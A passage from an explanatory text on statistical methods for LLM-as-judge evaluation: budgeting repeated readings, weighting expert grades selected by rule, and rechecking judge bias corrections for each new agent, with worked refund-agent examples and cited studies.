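A judge may give the same run different scores on different readings. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, suggest using more of the repeated readings on the items whose scores vary most. The judge first scores every item a few times to estimate the variance of each item's scores, and their method then divides the remaining readings roughly in proportion to that variance.

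Suppose two runs have score variances of 0.1 and 0.9, and the evaluator can make 20 readings in total. With ten readings each, the standard error is 0.10 for the first run and 0.30 for the second. With two readings for the first and 18 for the second, it is 0.22 for both, so the larger error falls. On a set of rated chat answers, the method needed about half as many readings as the nearest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error.

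This suits an evaluator who needs a reliable score for every run. If only the overall average matters, the number of readings should instead be proportional to the standard deviation, which would mean five and 15. If the judge nearly always gives the same grade when it rereads a run, as the OSWorld-Pro judges did, repeated readings add little.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* that when several judges are available, each item should go to the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. For example, a judge that costs 10 cents per reading with a variance of 0.5 is better than one that costs $1 with a variance of 0.1, because ten readings from the first also cost $1 and their average has a variance of 0.05.

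Both methods assume that a judge's errors average to zero over many readings. A cheap judge that always passes unauthorized refunds has no variance, so it would look like the best choice. Repeated readings reduce noise, but the expert sample is still needed to measure bias.

### Sending doubtful and high-stakes runs to experts

An operator will want experts to read the runs where the judge is unsure or where a mistake would be serious. Treating those runs as a random sample will make the correction wrong, because the judge errs more often on doubtful runs than on the rest.

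The simplest solution is to keep two sets of expert grades. The operator calculates the correction from grades on a random sample of runs, and uses grades on the doubtful and high-stakes runs only to fix those cases.

It is more efficient to use all of the grades and weight them. Suppose the judge reports low confidence on 400 of the 2,000 refund runs. Experts grade 60 of these and 40 of the other 1,600:

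| Group | Runs | Expert grades | Judge too lenient | Judge too harsh | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 400 | 60 | 21 | 6 | −25 points |
| Other | 1,600 | 40 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 points |

The two groups need to be weighted by their true sizes, because doubtful runs make up 60% of the sample but only 20% of all runs. The weighted average difference is 0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × (−2.5) = −7 points, which again gives an estimated success rate of 63%. Pooling the 100 grades without weights would give a difference of −16 points and a success rate of 54%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 for a random sample of the same size, because the experts spent more of their time on runs where they and the judge often disagree.

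When each run has its own chance of going to an expert, the general form is:

correction = (1/*N*) × sum over graded runs of (expert grade − judge grade) / chance of selection

A run with a 15% chance of selection represents about seven runs, and one with a 2.5% chance represents 40. If every refund above $500 goes to an expert, each of those runs has a 100% chance of selection and represents only itself.

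The evaluator has to set each run's chance of going to an expert by a rule, and record that chance. The rule may use anything known before the expert reads the run, such as the refund amount, the judge's confidence or a disagreement between two judges. If colleagues send the expert whichever runs seem odd to them, nobody knows the chances and the weights can't be calculated. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting to rank models from human comparisons, and works out which comparisons people should label to get the narrowest intervals for a given budget.

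Every run must also have some chance of selection, even if the judge is confident about it, because a judge can be confidently wrong, as Mohammadi's was about the invented subscription cancellation. But a very small chance is risky too. In the example, one disagreement among 40 confident runs moves the estimate by 2 points, so the calculated standard error is uncertain.

### Rechecking the correction for each new agent

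Reusing a correction for a new agent saves expert time, but it can rank the wrong agent first. Suppose a second refund agent succeeds on 60% of runs, 3 points below the first. It writes more convincing closing messages, so the judge fails only 50% of its bad runs, compared with 75% of the first agent's. The judge then passes 78% of all the second agent's runs. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the first agent gives 74%, so the second agent appears to lead by 11 points.

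In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal with real data. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions in mathematics and biology. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
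|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In mathematics, each judge graded both models' answers about equally well, although the uncertainty was large. In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. In one biology case, using the same correction for both models made the less accurate model appear better, with an interval that excluded a tie.

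The correction divides by *J*, so a given mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when *J* is small. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the judge had a *J* of 0.3 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, and a shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw judge scores. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *J* with an interval, as well as the difference between them. A shared correction isn't justified if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and it may still be wrong if the interval includes zero, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

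Landesberg and Narayan's check is simpler. Experts grade some of the new agent's runs, and the evaluator tests whether the corrected judge scores are right on average. In their study, three of the four other systems passed. The fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, failed because its corrected scores were 31 points too high. In a separate test on programming problems, the correction also failed when GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions.

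With differences as variable as those in the refund sample, 50 expert grades measure the remaining bias to within about 9 points, and 200 grades to within about 4.5. An agent can therefore pass a check of 50 runs and still have a score that is 5 points too high. It is usually better to use the new grades to calculate a separate correction for the new agent, because the corrected score's interval then shows how uncertain it is.

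The correction, like the test of the judge, needs redoing whenever the agent, its harness or the judge changes. A service that runs for months also needs a new random sample from time to time, because customers' requests may change even if the software doesn't.

Comparing two agents takes more expert grades than measuring one. If each agent has 2,000 judged runs and 100 expert grades, and the two sets of errors are independent, the difference between their corrected success rates has a margin of about ±9 points. Running both agents on the same tasks and having experts grade the same sample for both can narrow this margin, because some of the random variation from the choice of tasks cancels out. Otherwise, detecting a gap of 5 points takes roughly four times as many runs and expert grades for each agent.
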